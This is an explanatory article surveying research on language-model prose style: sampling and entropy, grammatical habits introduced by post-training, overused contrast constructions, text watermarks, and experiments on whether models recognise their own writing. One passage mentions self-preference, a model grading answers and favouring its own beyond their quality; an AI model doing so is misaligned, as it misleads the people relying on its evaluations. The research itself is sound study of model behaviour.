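# The writing style of language models, and whether models recognise their own output

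## How a language model comes to have a style, and what counts as recognising it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and their prose has habits, such as favourite words, favourite sentence shapes and a fairly even rhythm. Linguists and computer scientists measure these habits and try to trace them to how developers train the models. Researchers also study whether models can use the same habits as evidence of who wrote a text, and in particular whether a model can recognise its own unsigned writing.

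### How a model writes

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The process repeats with the extended text until the program draws a token that marks the end of the answer.

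Some positions leave almost no choice and others leave plenty. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), an article by the company that develops Claude, has a good example of each. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is right. After "The weather today was cold and", either "grey" or "overcast" would serve. Suppose, with invented numbers and just four candidates at each position, that a model makes these predictions:

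| Position | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "Principia" | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.17 nats |
| After "cold and" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.28 nats |

The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and its unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.97 has a surprise of 0.03 nats; one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61. Entropy is the average surprise to expect at a position, with each candidate weighted by its own probability:

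H = −Σ p ln p

For the Newton sentence, that gives 0.97 × 0.03 + 3 × (0.01 × 4.61), or about 0.17 nats. For the weather sentence, it gives 0.4 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30, or about 1.28 nats. Low entropy means a confident prediction. With four candidates, entropy reaches its maximum of 1.39 nats when all four are equally likely, so the weather prediction is almost as uncertain as possible.

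Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token before seeing it, while surprise measures how unlikely the model considered the token that came. If a model is very sure the next word is "Mathematica" and then reads a different one, entropy is low but surprise is high. When a model samples its own tokens, surprise matches entropy on average, as Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*. The two need not match when the model reads someone else's words, which is why research on authorship often uses both.

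A text's perplexity is the exponential of its average surprise per token. If every position in the model's own writing were like the weather sentence, the perplexity would be about 3.6, as if the model were choosing each time among three or four equally likely tokens. If every position were like the Newton sentence, it would be about 1.2. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a text with low perplexity for one model may have high perplexity for another.

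Operators can also change how tokens are drawn without changing the model, usually by setting the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one makes the likely tokens even likelier, and a higher one brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 0.5, the weather probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing.

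A model's style comes from the open positions, where several different words could come next. Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 40% in places where human writers choose it 10% of the time. Nobody would notice in a single sentence, but the excess would be easy to count over a thousand pages. A word, phrase or construction that a model uses far more often than human writers do is called a tell. Anthropic gives two examples from AI prose in general, the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly".

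### Where the preferences come from

Training happens in two broad phases. In pretraining, developers give the model an enormous collection of text and adjust it, token by token, to assign a higher probability to the actual next token. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether that is the opening of a recipe or of an angry forum post. Asvin G. and Lindsey stress that the model's output never affects what it sees during this phase, since the training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. They cite a common view, which goes back to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, that a base model is a simulator that can produce any of the characters in its training data and has no particular identity of its own. If so, a base model would have no single style either, but a very wide range of styles, and the prompt would determine which one it uses.

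Post-training turns the base model into one that answers questions. OLMo 3, an openly documented model, went through a typical sequence. Its developers first trained it on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally with rewards for answers that a program could check. Developers usually train the model only on the replies, not the user's messages, so all the adjustment is to how it writes as the assistant. They select those replies for being helpful, correct or well liked rather than typical of human text. A turn of phrase that raters prefer or reward programs score highly can therefore spread well beyond the answers that were rewarded.

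Post-training gives a chat model its default voice, the Assistant persona. The model writes as the Assistant unless a user asks for another character, such as a pirate or a scientist. The Assistant's prose differs measurably from a base model's, including in its grammar. Researchers had already described one side effect of post-training as a loss of diversity, in which the model's predictions become more concentrated and its repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike.

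Developers release models in families, such as Meta's Llama, Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen. Models in the same family share training data and methods, so they probably share some habits of style too. Habits common to several families need another explanation, perhaps overlapping training text or similar tastes among the people who rate answers.

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style by counting features such as word frequencies and sentence lengths, is older than language models. Its best-known success came in the 1960s, when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace used the rates of small words such as "upon" to assign the disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison. Small words work well because writers rarely think about them. The same reasoning applies to a language model, because its probabilities at thousands of unimportant positions in a text together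 form a profile of its style.

### Three questions about who wrote a text

Research on AI authorship asks three things that are easy to run together:

1. Did an AI write this text, or a person?
2. Which model, or which model family, wrote it?
3. Did the model that is now reading the text write it?

A system can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, someone who has learned how chatbot prose generally reads can spot AI text without knowing whether Claude or Llama wrote it. Success on the last question is usually called *self-recognition*, which *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) defines as a model's capacity to identify texts it has generated.

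The overlap can mislead experimenters. Suppose a researcher shows a model two summaries, one by the model and one by a person, and asks which is its own. A model that could only tell AI prose from human prose would pick correctly every time, and the result would look like self-recognition. Adding texts by other models tests whether the model can also tell its own prose from theirs. *Know Thyself?* (2025) did this with ten models, asking each whether it had written a text and which of the ten had written it. Performance at naming the author stayed close to chance. On the yes-or-no question, most of the models scored below 90%, which a model would get by always answering "no" if one text in ten were its own.

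A model can also judge authorship by cruder cues, such as length. Chat models tend to write longer texts than people do. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) let length vary between authors and found that the chat version of Llama 3 correctly treated the longer text as more likely to be its own. The base version also used length but got the relationship backwards.

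### What a model has to go on

A person may recognise an old essay because they remember writing it, but a language model has no memory of what it wrote in other conversations. Its internal settings stay fixed while people use it, and each conversation starts from whatever text the user and the operator supply. If a researcher pastes in a story that the model produced in another conversation, the model can only judge from the text whether it wrote the story, unless the product keeps notes and feeds them back in as text.

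So self-recognition across conversations has to be a judgement of resemblance. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) asked a chat model about its own ordinary output, and the model gave the answer "Me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88. That probability fell sharply for text the same model had generated at temperatures of 2.5 and above, where sampling is so random that the prose becomes incoherent and no longer resembles the model's usual writing.

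To judge whether a text resembles its own writing, a model must also have some familiarity with its own style, which it probably gets from post-training. The base version of Llama 3 could barely tell its own output, or the chat version's, from human text. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model needs earlier exposure to text like its own. They compared versions of only one small model, so their result supports the idea but does not settle it.

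Within a single conversation, by contrast, the model can still draw on its internal processing of the earlier text. Asvin G. and Lindsey asked a Llama model to report whether someone else had put words at the start of its answer. It often could, seemingly by comparing the answer with a topic it had already settled on while reading the question. A model can't make that comparison for a text from another conversation.

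### Asking the model, and not asking it

Explicit recognition is a model's ability to identify its own text when asked who wrote it. Researchers can measure it by the model's answer or by the probability the model gives to "Me" or "yes". Implicit recognition is a difference in how a model processes or rates its own text when nobody has mentioned authorship. One form is greater confidence, since post-trained models predict the next token with far lower entropy when they read their own output. Another possible sign is self-preference, where a model grading answers favours its own more than their quality deserves.

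Explicit answers are imperfect evidence of recognition because post-training shapes what a chat model says about itself. In *Know Thyself?*, most of the models hardly ever answered "yes". They may have been unable to recognise their text, or have had a strong habit of denying authorship. The paper leaves both readings open, so its low scores are weaker evidence of inability than they appear.

Implicit measures avoid that problem, but low entropy shows only that a text is predictable to the model, which can happen for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. Famous passages are the clearest case, because texts such as Shakespeare's works and the Declaration of Independence appear many times in training data. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* reports very low entropy on such passages and a near-zero probability for the answer "Me". Predictability alone therefore cannot explain the explicit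 answer.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found more direct evidence that a model could process text differently without correctly reporting its source, or the reverse. The internal signals behind their Llama model's stated judgement about words inserted into its answer were not among those they had linked to surprise and entropy. If this holds more widely, a wrong answer would not rule out a difference in processing. They tested this on only one model and a handful of simple prompts.

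### Watermarks

Unlike natural style, which is a by-product of training, a watermark is a pattern that a developer adds on purpose and that readers cannot see. According to the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka, a secret key and the last few tokens together set a pseudorandom score for each candidate for the next token, and the random draw leans towards candidates with favourable scores. In the weather sentence this might tip the choice to "overcast", and a few lines later, after different words, to "grey". Anyone who holds the key can recompute the scores and check whether the words in a text fit them better than they would by chance. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark of this kind for future Claude models, based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, to comply with the EU AI Act. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) quotes Article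 50 of the Act, which requires AI output to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated".

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* commits the company to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, from launch and wherever the model is used. It also promises to add the mark to older models. The law gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), so the duty now covers older Claude models too. OpenAI's plan is narrower. Rijo's *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (2026) reported in October that the company would mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU and let API customers in any country turn on the mark for some models.

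A watermark needs entropy, meaning several plausible next words that the key chooses among. After "Principia" there is no such choice, and factual passages and computer code carry less of the pattern because they offer fewer choices. Longer passages are easier to detect because they offer more. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector, set to a false-alarm rate of 1%, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and about 95% of 400-token ones, but did substantially worse on mathematics. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

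Even a clear detection leaves open whose ideas a text expresses. If Claude translates a person's essay, Claude chooses every word and the translation carries the mark, but the ideas are the person's. The Claude key also cannot show that a person or another company's model wrote a text. Commercial detection software has no key and works from tells and similar patterns. The self-recognition experiments of 2024 and 2025 predate the Claude and ChatGPT watermarks, so the models from those two lines that took part were judging unmarked text.

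## Grammar: human and machine continuations of the same texts

People write differently in a news report and in a film script, so a fair comparison of human and machine grammar has to hold subject and genre fixed. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues did this in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) by asking models to continue texts for which the researchers already had the human continuation. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025.

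The researchers collected 12,000 English texts in six genres (academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs and screen scripts) and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They asked each model to continue the first passage for 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the result with the second passage, the human author's own continuation. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, along with a small and a large Llama 3, each in a base and a post-trained version. Some models refused or gave unusable answers, so only 8,290 texts had a continuation from all six. The researchers used a second collection of 9,615 texts, drawn from a standard corpus of American English, as a check.

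A program then counted 66 features in each passage. The list comes from the linguist Douglas Biber, who used it in the 1980s to describe how genres differ. Most are grammatical, such as tenses, passives and types of clause, but a few concern vocabulary, such as average word length.

### The largest gaps

These four features separated GPT-4o from the human authors most clearly:

| Feature | GPT-4o's rate relative to humans | Effect size (Cohen's d) | Invented example |
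|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | 5.3 times | 1.38 | *Wiping the counter*, Maria watched the last customer leave. |
| Clause with "that" as its subject | 2.6 times | 0.77 | She kept the letter *that ended the quarrel*. |
| Nominalization | 2.1 times | 1.23 | The *announcement* caused *confusion*. |
| Phrasal coordination | 1.9 times | 0.81 | The house offered *shelter and warmth*. |

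A present participial clause uses an "-ing" verb to add a second action to a sentence. A nominalization is a noun made from a verb or an adjective. Without nominalizations, the example might read "People were confused when they heard". Phrasal coordination joins two words or phrases of the same kind, while clausal coordination joins two whole statements. The effect size compares the average gap with the variation between texts, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Clauses with "that" have a higher ratio than nominalizations but a smaller effect size, probably because they are rarer, so their count in a 500-word passage varies more by chance.

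All four constructions add information without starting a new sentence. Reinhart and colleagues describe the resulting style as dense and noun-heavy, and the post-trained Llama models wrote in the same way. But the style differs from formal human prose. GPT-4o used the agentless passive ("The window was broken"), which is common in academic writing, at about half the human rate. The models also differed from each other in how often they joined whole clauses with "and". Both versions of GPT-4o did so less often than people, while every Llama model did so more often.

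Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on all the counts together to sort passages among seven sources, one human and six machine. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and it labelled only 4.2% of the machine passages as human. Most of its mistakes were between the larger and smaller versions of the same model, so size made little difference to grammar, and the larger models were no closer to the human authors.

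### Base models write more like people

Post-training made a much bigger difference than size. The base versions of Llama 3 used most of the features at close to human rates. The post-trained models, including GPT-4o, used present participial clauses at two to five times the human rate and nominalizations at one and a half to two times. A base Llama and its post-trained counterpart were trained on the same pretraining text, so post-training must have added these habits or greatly strengthened them. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the preferences of the people who rated answers, or training on tasks such as summarizing, but the companies haven't published enough detail to tell which.

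Base models still don't write exactly like people. A simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature separately distinguished the base Llamas from people about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the post-trained models. A classifier that could also use combinations of features did better on the base models. This is because the base models use the features at roughly human rates but combine them in less human ways.

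*Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how often a reply in a conversation reuses the grammatical patterns of the previous turn. Base models were at or near the human level, while every post-trained model was above it. Much of this excess had little to do with echoing the other speaker, since post-trained replies also overlapped more with unrelated turns.

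*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) seems to point the other way. It tested 13 models, including some base models, and found that all differed from human text on at least 15 of 24 features. But it counted any difference above 10%, so a small excess counts the same as a fivefold one. Many of the features also concern wording or layout, such as "delve into", headings and numbered lists. A base model can therefore differ from human text on many of these features and still have nearly human grammar.

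### Biber's dimensions

Features tend to come in groups. A story has many past-tense verbs and also many uses of "he" and "she", because it tells what people did. In 1988 Biber measured 67 features across 23 kinds of speech and writing, then applied factor analysis, a statistical method for finding measurements that rise and fall together. This produced six groups of features, or dimensions, which Biber named after what the features do in a text:

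| Dimension | One end | Other end | Typical of the first end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved | Informational | "you", present tense, verbs such as "think" |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative | past tense, "he" and "she" |
| 3 | Situation-dependent reference | Explicit reference | "here", "yesterday" |
| 4 | Open persuasion | Neutral exposition | "must", "should" |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract | passives, "therefore" |
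| 6 | Elaboration on the spot | Integrated information | "I believe that …" |

To score a text, a program works out how many standard deviations each feature's rate is above or below the average. In the simplest version, it then adds the values for features at one end of a dimension and subtracts those for features at the other. A story that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in past-tense verbs and 1.0 above in third-person pronouns would get 2.5 points towards "narrative" from those two features.

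*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compares 16 models on the dimensions. Each model read the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of recent British English and continued them, and the researchers compared its continuations with the rest of the human texts. Human authors also change style within a text, and on the first dimension the second parts of their texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. To allow for this, the benchmark divides the average gap between model and human by the standard error of the difference between the two human parts.

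All of the models shifted towards explicit reference, many very strongly, and most became more informational and less abstract. This agrees with the earlier experiment's results for individual features, because in Biber's analysis nominalizations and phrasal coordination belong to explicit reference, and agentless passives belong to the abstract end of the fifth dimension. On average, the models reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well.

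The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, came closest to the human texts, differing from them about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. OpenAI's older base model, davinci-002, also did well, particularly on explicit reference, where most models failed. So base models also have an advantage in a second corpus, with a different scoring method.

Part of the gap may come from the chat format as well as from post-training itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo is post-trained, but in the benchmark it matched human style very well when run at a temperature of 1 in completion mode, where it continues a text without a chat format. At a temperature of 0 in the same mode, it was among the worst of all. The wording of the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, also mattered. When Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo ChatGPT's long system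 prompt instead of a short request to continue the text, its style moved away from its own earlier output and closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

The models did worse in Czech, and several couldn't produce usable text. The best overall Czech score, from Claude 3 Opus, was about as bad as the worst English scores. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable, because the Czech version has eight dimensions and uses a different corpus, but the difference is large. No fully base model wrote usable Czech, so the benchmark can't show whether post-training has the same effect in that language.

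### Nouns in place of verbs

Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, instead gave the model only a topic and a genre. Their human texts were 50 argumentative essays by college students and the openings of 50 Wikipedia articles. In November 2023 they had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, write essays and encyclopedia entries on the same topics.

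GPT-3.5 used more nouns, nominalizations and adjectives placed before nouns than the human writers did, and fewer past-tense verbs, adverbs and pronouns. Its 50 most frequent words included 18 content words, among them "ethical", "education" and "challenges", while the 50 most frequent in the human texts included only two, "people" and "other". Small grammatical words were rarer in the machine texts, except for "and", which GPT-3.5 used heavily to link phrases.

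Some of this is a difference between genres, since Wikipedia articles are also dense with nouns. On the dimension that measured density of information, both kinds of GPT-3.5 text resembled the human Wikipedia articles, while the student essays differed. A second dimension separated GPT-3.5 from both groups of human writers. GPT-3.5's texts tended towards nominalizations and phrasal coordination, and the human texts towards adverbs and passives. This is close to what Reinhart and colleagues found in GPT-4o, and it isn't just a result of comparing the model with students.

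Verbs carry tense and mood, which tie a sentence to a time and to a claim about the world. Dentella and colleagues suggest that a model avoids this part of grammar because it lacks human communicative intentions and can't assess whether a statement is true. The results for base models count against this explanation, since a base Llama has no more communicative intention than a post-trained one, yet its grammar is much closer to human grammar. Post-training is the simpler explanation, and the only model Dentella and colleagues tested had already been post-trained.

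They also report that GPT-3.5 varied its style less between genres than people did, though how much less depended a good deal on the prompt. Their rank statistics can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen essay and a randomly chosen encyclopedia entry fall in the usual order on the main dimension of small-word use. That chance was about 98% for the human texts. For GPT-3.5 it was 52%, hardly better than a coin toss, when the model was prompted to pretend to be a student and write 1,000 words, and 93% with a plainer request for "a college argumentative essay". On the second dimension, the model's two genres were much closer together than the human ones under either prompt.

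### When a model revises a person's text

Many people use a model to improve a draft rather than write from scratch. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) studied this in papers on natural language processing, the field that builds language models. They compared 20,259 papers from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to December 2024, after ChatGPT became available. Differences between the two periods could also reflect new research topics or fashions, so they had GPT-3.5 Turbo revise 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and compared the revisions with the originals. The prompts were ones that colleagues and students said they used, such as "Please polish the following text". If a change appears in both comparisons, models are its likely cause.

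Of about 1,000 measurements, 24 were selected for consistently distinguishing the earlier papers from the later ones. Adverbial clauses (such as "because the data were noisy") and punctuation were among the strongest in both comparisons. Passages revised by GPT-3.5 had more adverbial clauses, commas and proper nouns than the originals, and their words were longer. The originals had more brackets. The best single sign of revision was the age at which people typically learn the words, which was higher in the revised passages.

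The 24 features explained 29% of the variation between original and revised passages, but only 5.6% of the variation between the two periods. The second effect should be weaker, because nobody knows which of the later papers were written with a model's help. Very common words such as "the" and "of" were the strongest sign of a later paper, but GPT-3.5's revisions contained fewer of them, so their rise in published papers must have another cause.

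Some of the earlier findings don't carry over to revision. For example, human scientific prose had more conjunctions than the revised versions, although post-trained models use phrasal coordination heavily in their own continuations. The shift away from a personal style is clearer. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model had half as many pronouns as essays they wrote alone, with 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. People revising essays typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%.

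### Genre and the choice of human text

The parallel design gives a model 500 words of the author's writing to imitate. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) gave models only a description of a situation, such as a conversation between particular speakers or a news article on a certain subject, and left them to work out the appropriate style. Seven post-trained open models wrote in five genres, and the researchers counted Biber's 67 features.

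Present participial clauses and nominalizations were again more frequent in the machine text, in every genre and for every model, except when the Qwen models wrote fiction. The overuse of these two features therefore doesn't depend on the parallel design. All the models also used longer words than people in all five genres. The difference in nouns overall varied by genre. The models used more nouns than people did in conversation, fiction and how-to articles, but fewer in academic writing, where people already used many. An older comparison, *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, likewise found more nouns and adjectives in human journalism than in articles by early Llama, Mistral and Falcon models. Post-trained models thus use more nouns than people on average across many genres, but may not in a genre where human writing is already noun-heavy.

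The accuracy of the classifiers built by Reinhart and colleagues also depended on genre. They worked well on the second mixed collection, but their accuracy fell sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5. On the abstracts, classifiers trained on text from post-trained models still beat chance, but those trained on text from base models did not.

Rewording the prompt had less effect in the experiment by Nieth and colleagues than in the one on ChatGPT. When they varied the tone, formality and order of their instructions for the conversation task, the ranking of the models by distance from human speech stayed almost the same. Adding up to three human examples usually helped only a little. Further training can help much more. Reinhart's annotated reading list, *llm style*, describes a 2025 experiment on tweets by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, in which the gaps between human and model writing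 differed from the usual ones and shrank dramatically after the researchers trained the models on human tweets. A post-trained model therefore has a strong default style but can learn to write differently.

### The models of 2026

GPT-4o and Llama 3 are now old. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, and five smaller open ones. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays, and counted constructions that earlier psychological research had linked to slower or harder reading, rather than the features on Biber's list. These include stacked nouns, as in "school bus safety inspection", and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one, as in "the deadline swallowed our weekend".

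In the essays, all nine recent models used more of these inanimate subjects and more unusual word sequences than good student writers. In conversation, most of them also used more stacked nouns and left out the optional "that" more often, as in "the song she wrote". But the human conversation came from film and television subtitles, and scriptwriters write dialogue to be understood on first hearing. A chatbot explaining mortgages would probably use denser grammar than a film character even if it wrote exactly like a person.

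Clark and colleagues therefore added a comparison that keeps the meaning fixed. They translated each machine sentence into Japanese and back, and checked which constructions disappeared. Most of the difficult ones became rarer, so the models had used them when a plainer wording was available. Translation software tends to simplify human prose too, so this comparison doesn't show how much more often models do this than people.

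The translation test also adds to the evidence on post-training. The effects were small for the base version of OLMo 3, larger for the instruction-trained version, and as large as those of the leading models for the reasoning version. In Llama 3.1 they were small or absent even after post-training. The dense style of 2026 may therefore come partly from the newer practice of rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and code, in addition to whatever the tastes of human raters had already contributed.

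Clark and colleagues tested one way this could happen. They trained a small Qwen model to turn descriptions of events into sentences, rewarding correct sentences and subtracting a penalty for each token. Without the penalty, the model had no stable preference between "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". With the penalty, and with nothing to keep the model close to its original behaviour, it left out "that" in more than 98% of cases. The change spread to other phrases with an optional "that" which had not been part of the training, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that pressure to be brief can change a model's grammar, but not that the makers of Claude or GPT applied such pressure.

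Clark and colleagues also did not test whether people find the new models' prose harder to read. The only readers' ratings here come from the study of scientific writing, where 20 researchers judged passages revised by GPT-3.5 somewhat clearer than the originals. GPT-3.5 is much older than the new models, and several of the prompts asked it for clarity or readability.

Claude Opus 5.5, however, used fewer of the difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the gap was clearly larger than the margin of error. Clark and colleagues did not count participial clauses or nominalizations, so their results don't show whether either Claude model uses them at the fivefold and twofold rates measured in GPT-4o.

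## Balanced clauses and even rhythm

Readers often say they recognise AI prose by its balanced clauses and even rhythm. One pattern that draws complaints is "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." In *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), Boggia names this pattern after a figure from classical rhetoric, measures how often models use it, and tries to reduce it.

Epanorthosis means correcting something one has just said. Cicero used it in a speech against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Antithesis sets two opposed ideas side by side, as in "They built the bridge for trains, not for cars." A tricolon is a list of three parallel words or phrases, as in "The room was cold, dark and silent."

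The course example is a doubtful case of epanorthosis, because it denies a description that nobody, including the writer, had offered. It then supplies a grander one, which brings it closer to antithesis. The distinction affects the counts, because models overuse this pattern but use explicit self-corrections less than people do. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) counted self-corrections with markers such as "or rather" in argumentative essays, and found 0.17 per text for models and 0.40 for human experts.

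### Which genres have too much of it

Boggia compared short texts by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) with human texts in seven genres. The prompts asked for a genre and never mentioned corrections. A program cut every text into windows of a few hundred words and counted "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and the two-sentence version, "Not X. Y". These are the rates per 10,000 words:

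| Genre | Human | Claude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |

Claude overused the patterns in speeches and underused them in informal answers. The gaps in the other five genres could easily be due to chance. These two gaps could be as well, since neither remains significant after correcting for the seven genres tested. Sonnet and Opus accounted for the excess in speeches, while Haiku was at the human rate. The human speakers included Jefferson, Lincoln and Theodore Roosevelt, so a collection of modern speeches might give a different baseline.

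The detector also makes many mistakes. Boggia checked an Italian version of it against 206 windows two people had labelled by hand. In model text, 82% of the passages it flagged were real corrections, but in human text only 17% were, because people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrasts. If the English detector has similar error rates, the real figures for speeches would be about 27 for Claude and 2.5 for people, and those for informal answers about 1.1 and 1.4. Claude's excess in speeches would then be much larger than in the table, and its shortfall in answers would nearly disappear. These estimates are rough because they ignore the corrections the detector missed, and the 82% comes from only 26 windows.

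### Contrasts that nobody needed

Counts of related phrases in larger samples show a clearer excess. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,744 papers on natural language processing from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per 1,000 words, and "X, not Y" rose from 0.05 to 0.20. "Instead of" became rarer, so the increase didn't extend to every kind of contrast.

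Language models are a likely cause. The researchers gave recent GPT and Claude models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest, and the models used "rather than" in nearly every paper. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it no more than human authors did in 2019.

In Mandarin the equivalent construction is *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, found that five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. They counted a correction as needed if something in the context made X a live possibility and rejecting X told the reader something new. For example, the correction in "The bottleneck is not the processor, but the disk" is needed if a user has reported that a faster processor didn't help. If nobody has mentioned the processor, the first half of the sentence is unnecessary.

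Of 307 uses by models, 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, and only 1.3% were wrong. In the human texts, 33.3% were unnecessary, though that sample had only 33 uses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned the labels, and the researchers then audited them. In one example, a model writing about Lionel Messi's World Cup title denied that it was only a matter of having finally won, which nobody had suggested.

Two of the researchers who wrote the "rather than" paper labelled whether 1,000 uses of the phrase annoyed them, without knowing which period each use came from. One was annoyed by 11.5% of the uses from 2026 and 1.6% of those from 2019, and the other by 8.3% and none. Of the 116 uses from 2026 that annoyed at least one of them, only 13 annoyed both. Both researchers had expected the newer uses to annoy them more.

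Two other readers guessed whether short passages were by a person or a model. They took "rather than" as a sign of AI, but they did no better than chance at distinguishing between passages by GPT models and human passages from 2019. So although the phrase is common in AI prose, it doesn't reliably show who wrote a particular passage.

### Why training might favour it

Post-training rewards answers that raters prefer, and raters seem to like these contrasts. Zamaraeva and colleagues examined two public collections of answers rated by people. After allowing for length, answers containing "rather than" had 37% higher odds of being chosen in one collection and 24% higher odds in the other. AI raters showed a weaker preference or none.

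Developers also use reward models, which are programs trained to predict such ratings. Four of them scored a sentence higher with its "rather than" clause than with a plain clause of the same length in its place. Peng and colleagues tested five other reward models on unneeded Mandarin corrections. Three scored "not X, but Y" higher than the same content in the order "Y, not X" in 68 to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

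Evidence from open models at different stages of training is mixed. The Mandarin construction became more frequent after the first stage of post-training in all five families tested, and rose again after preference training in the two families with a model from that stage. But in Tülu 3, an openly documented model, the English "rather than" was no more frequent at the end of post-training than after its first stage. Most of the open models also used the Mandarin construction less than people did. The models that use it heavily are commercial, and their developers don't publish their preference data, so the proposed cause remains a plausible guess.

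Asking a model to be honest may also contribute. In a public collection of answers from 2023 models, each model was randomly assigned an instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest. The odds of "not X but Y" were 34% higher under the honesty instruction than under the helpfulness instruction, and the odds of "rather than" were 15% higher, while "not only X but Y" became less common. An easy way to sound careful is to name a stronger claim and reject it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

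### Turning it down

Boggia tried several remedies on Italian prompts for speeches, arguments and advertising. The simplest was one extra line in the prompt telling Claude to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. Others had a model write six drafts and kept the one with the fewest corrections, or asked for a rewrite of a finished draft. Boggia also trained an adapter, a small detachable addition to a model's weights, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The rates are again per 10,000 words:

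| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Extra line in the prompt: speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| Extra line in the prompt: arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Extra line in the prompt: advertising | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewrite | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Adapter trained on pairs, plain version preferred | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Adapter trained on plain versions only | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The extra line worked best on the larger models, with Sonnet and Opus dropping to zero. Its effect on advertising could be due to chance. The adapter trained on pairs learned to rank its training examples correctly but still wrote more corrections than before. Training on the plain versions alone almost eliminated the corrections.

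Boggia aimed to match human writing, which also contains about 14 corrections per 10,000 words in Italian speeches and 12 in arguments. An operator can apply the adapter at partial strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate in arguments fell to 12.3, but at a quarter strength, the rate in advertising rose from 68.5 to 96.0. The trials were small, and the human rate for arguments comes from a single author, Cesare Beccaria. Boggia also didn't measure whether the plainer texts kept their meaning.

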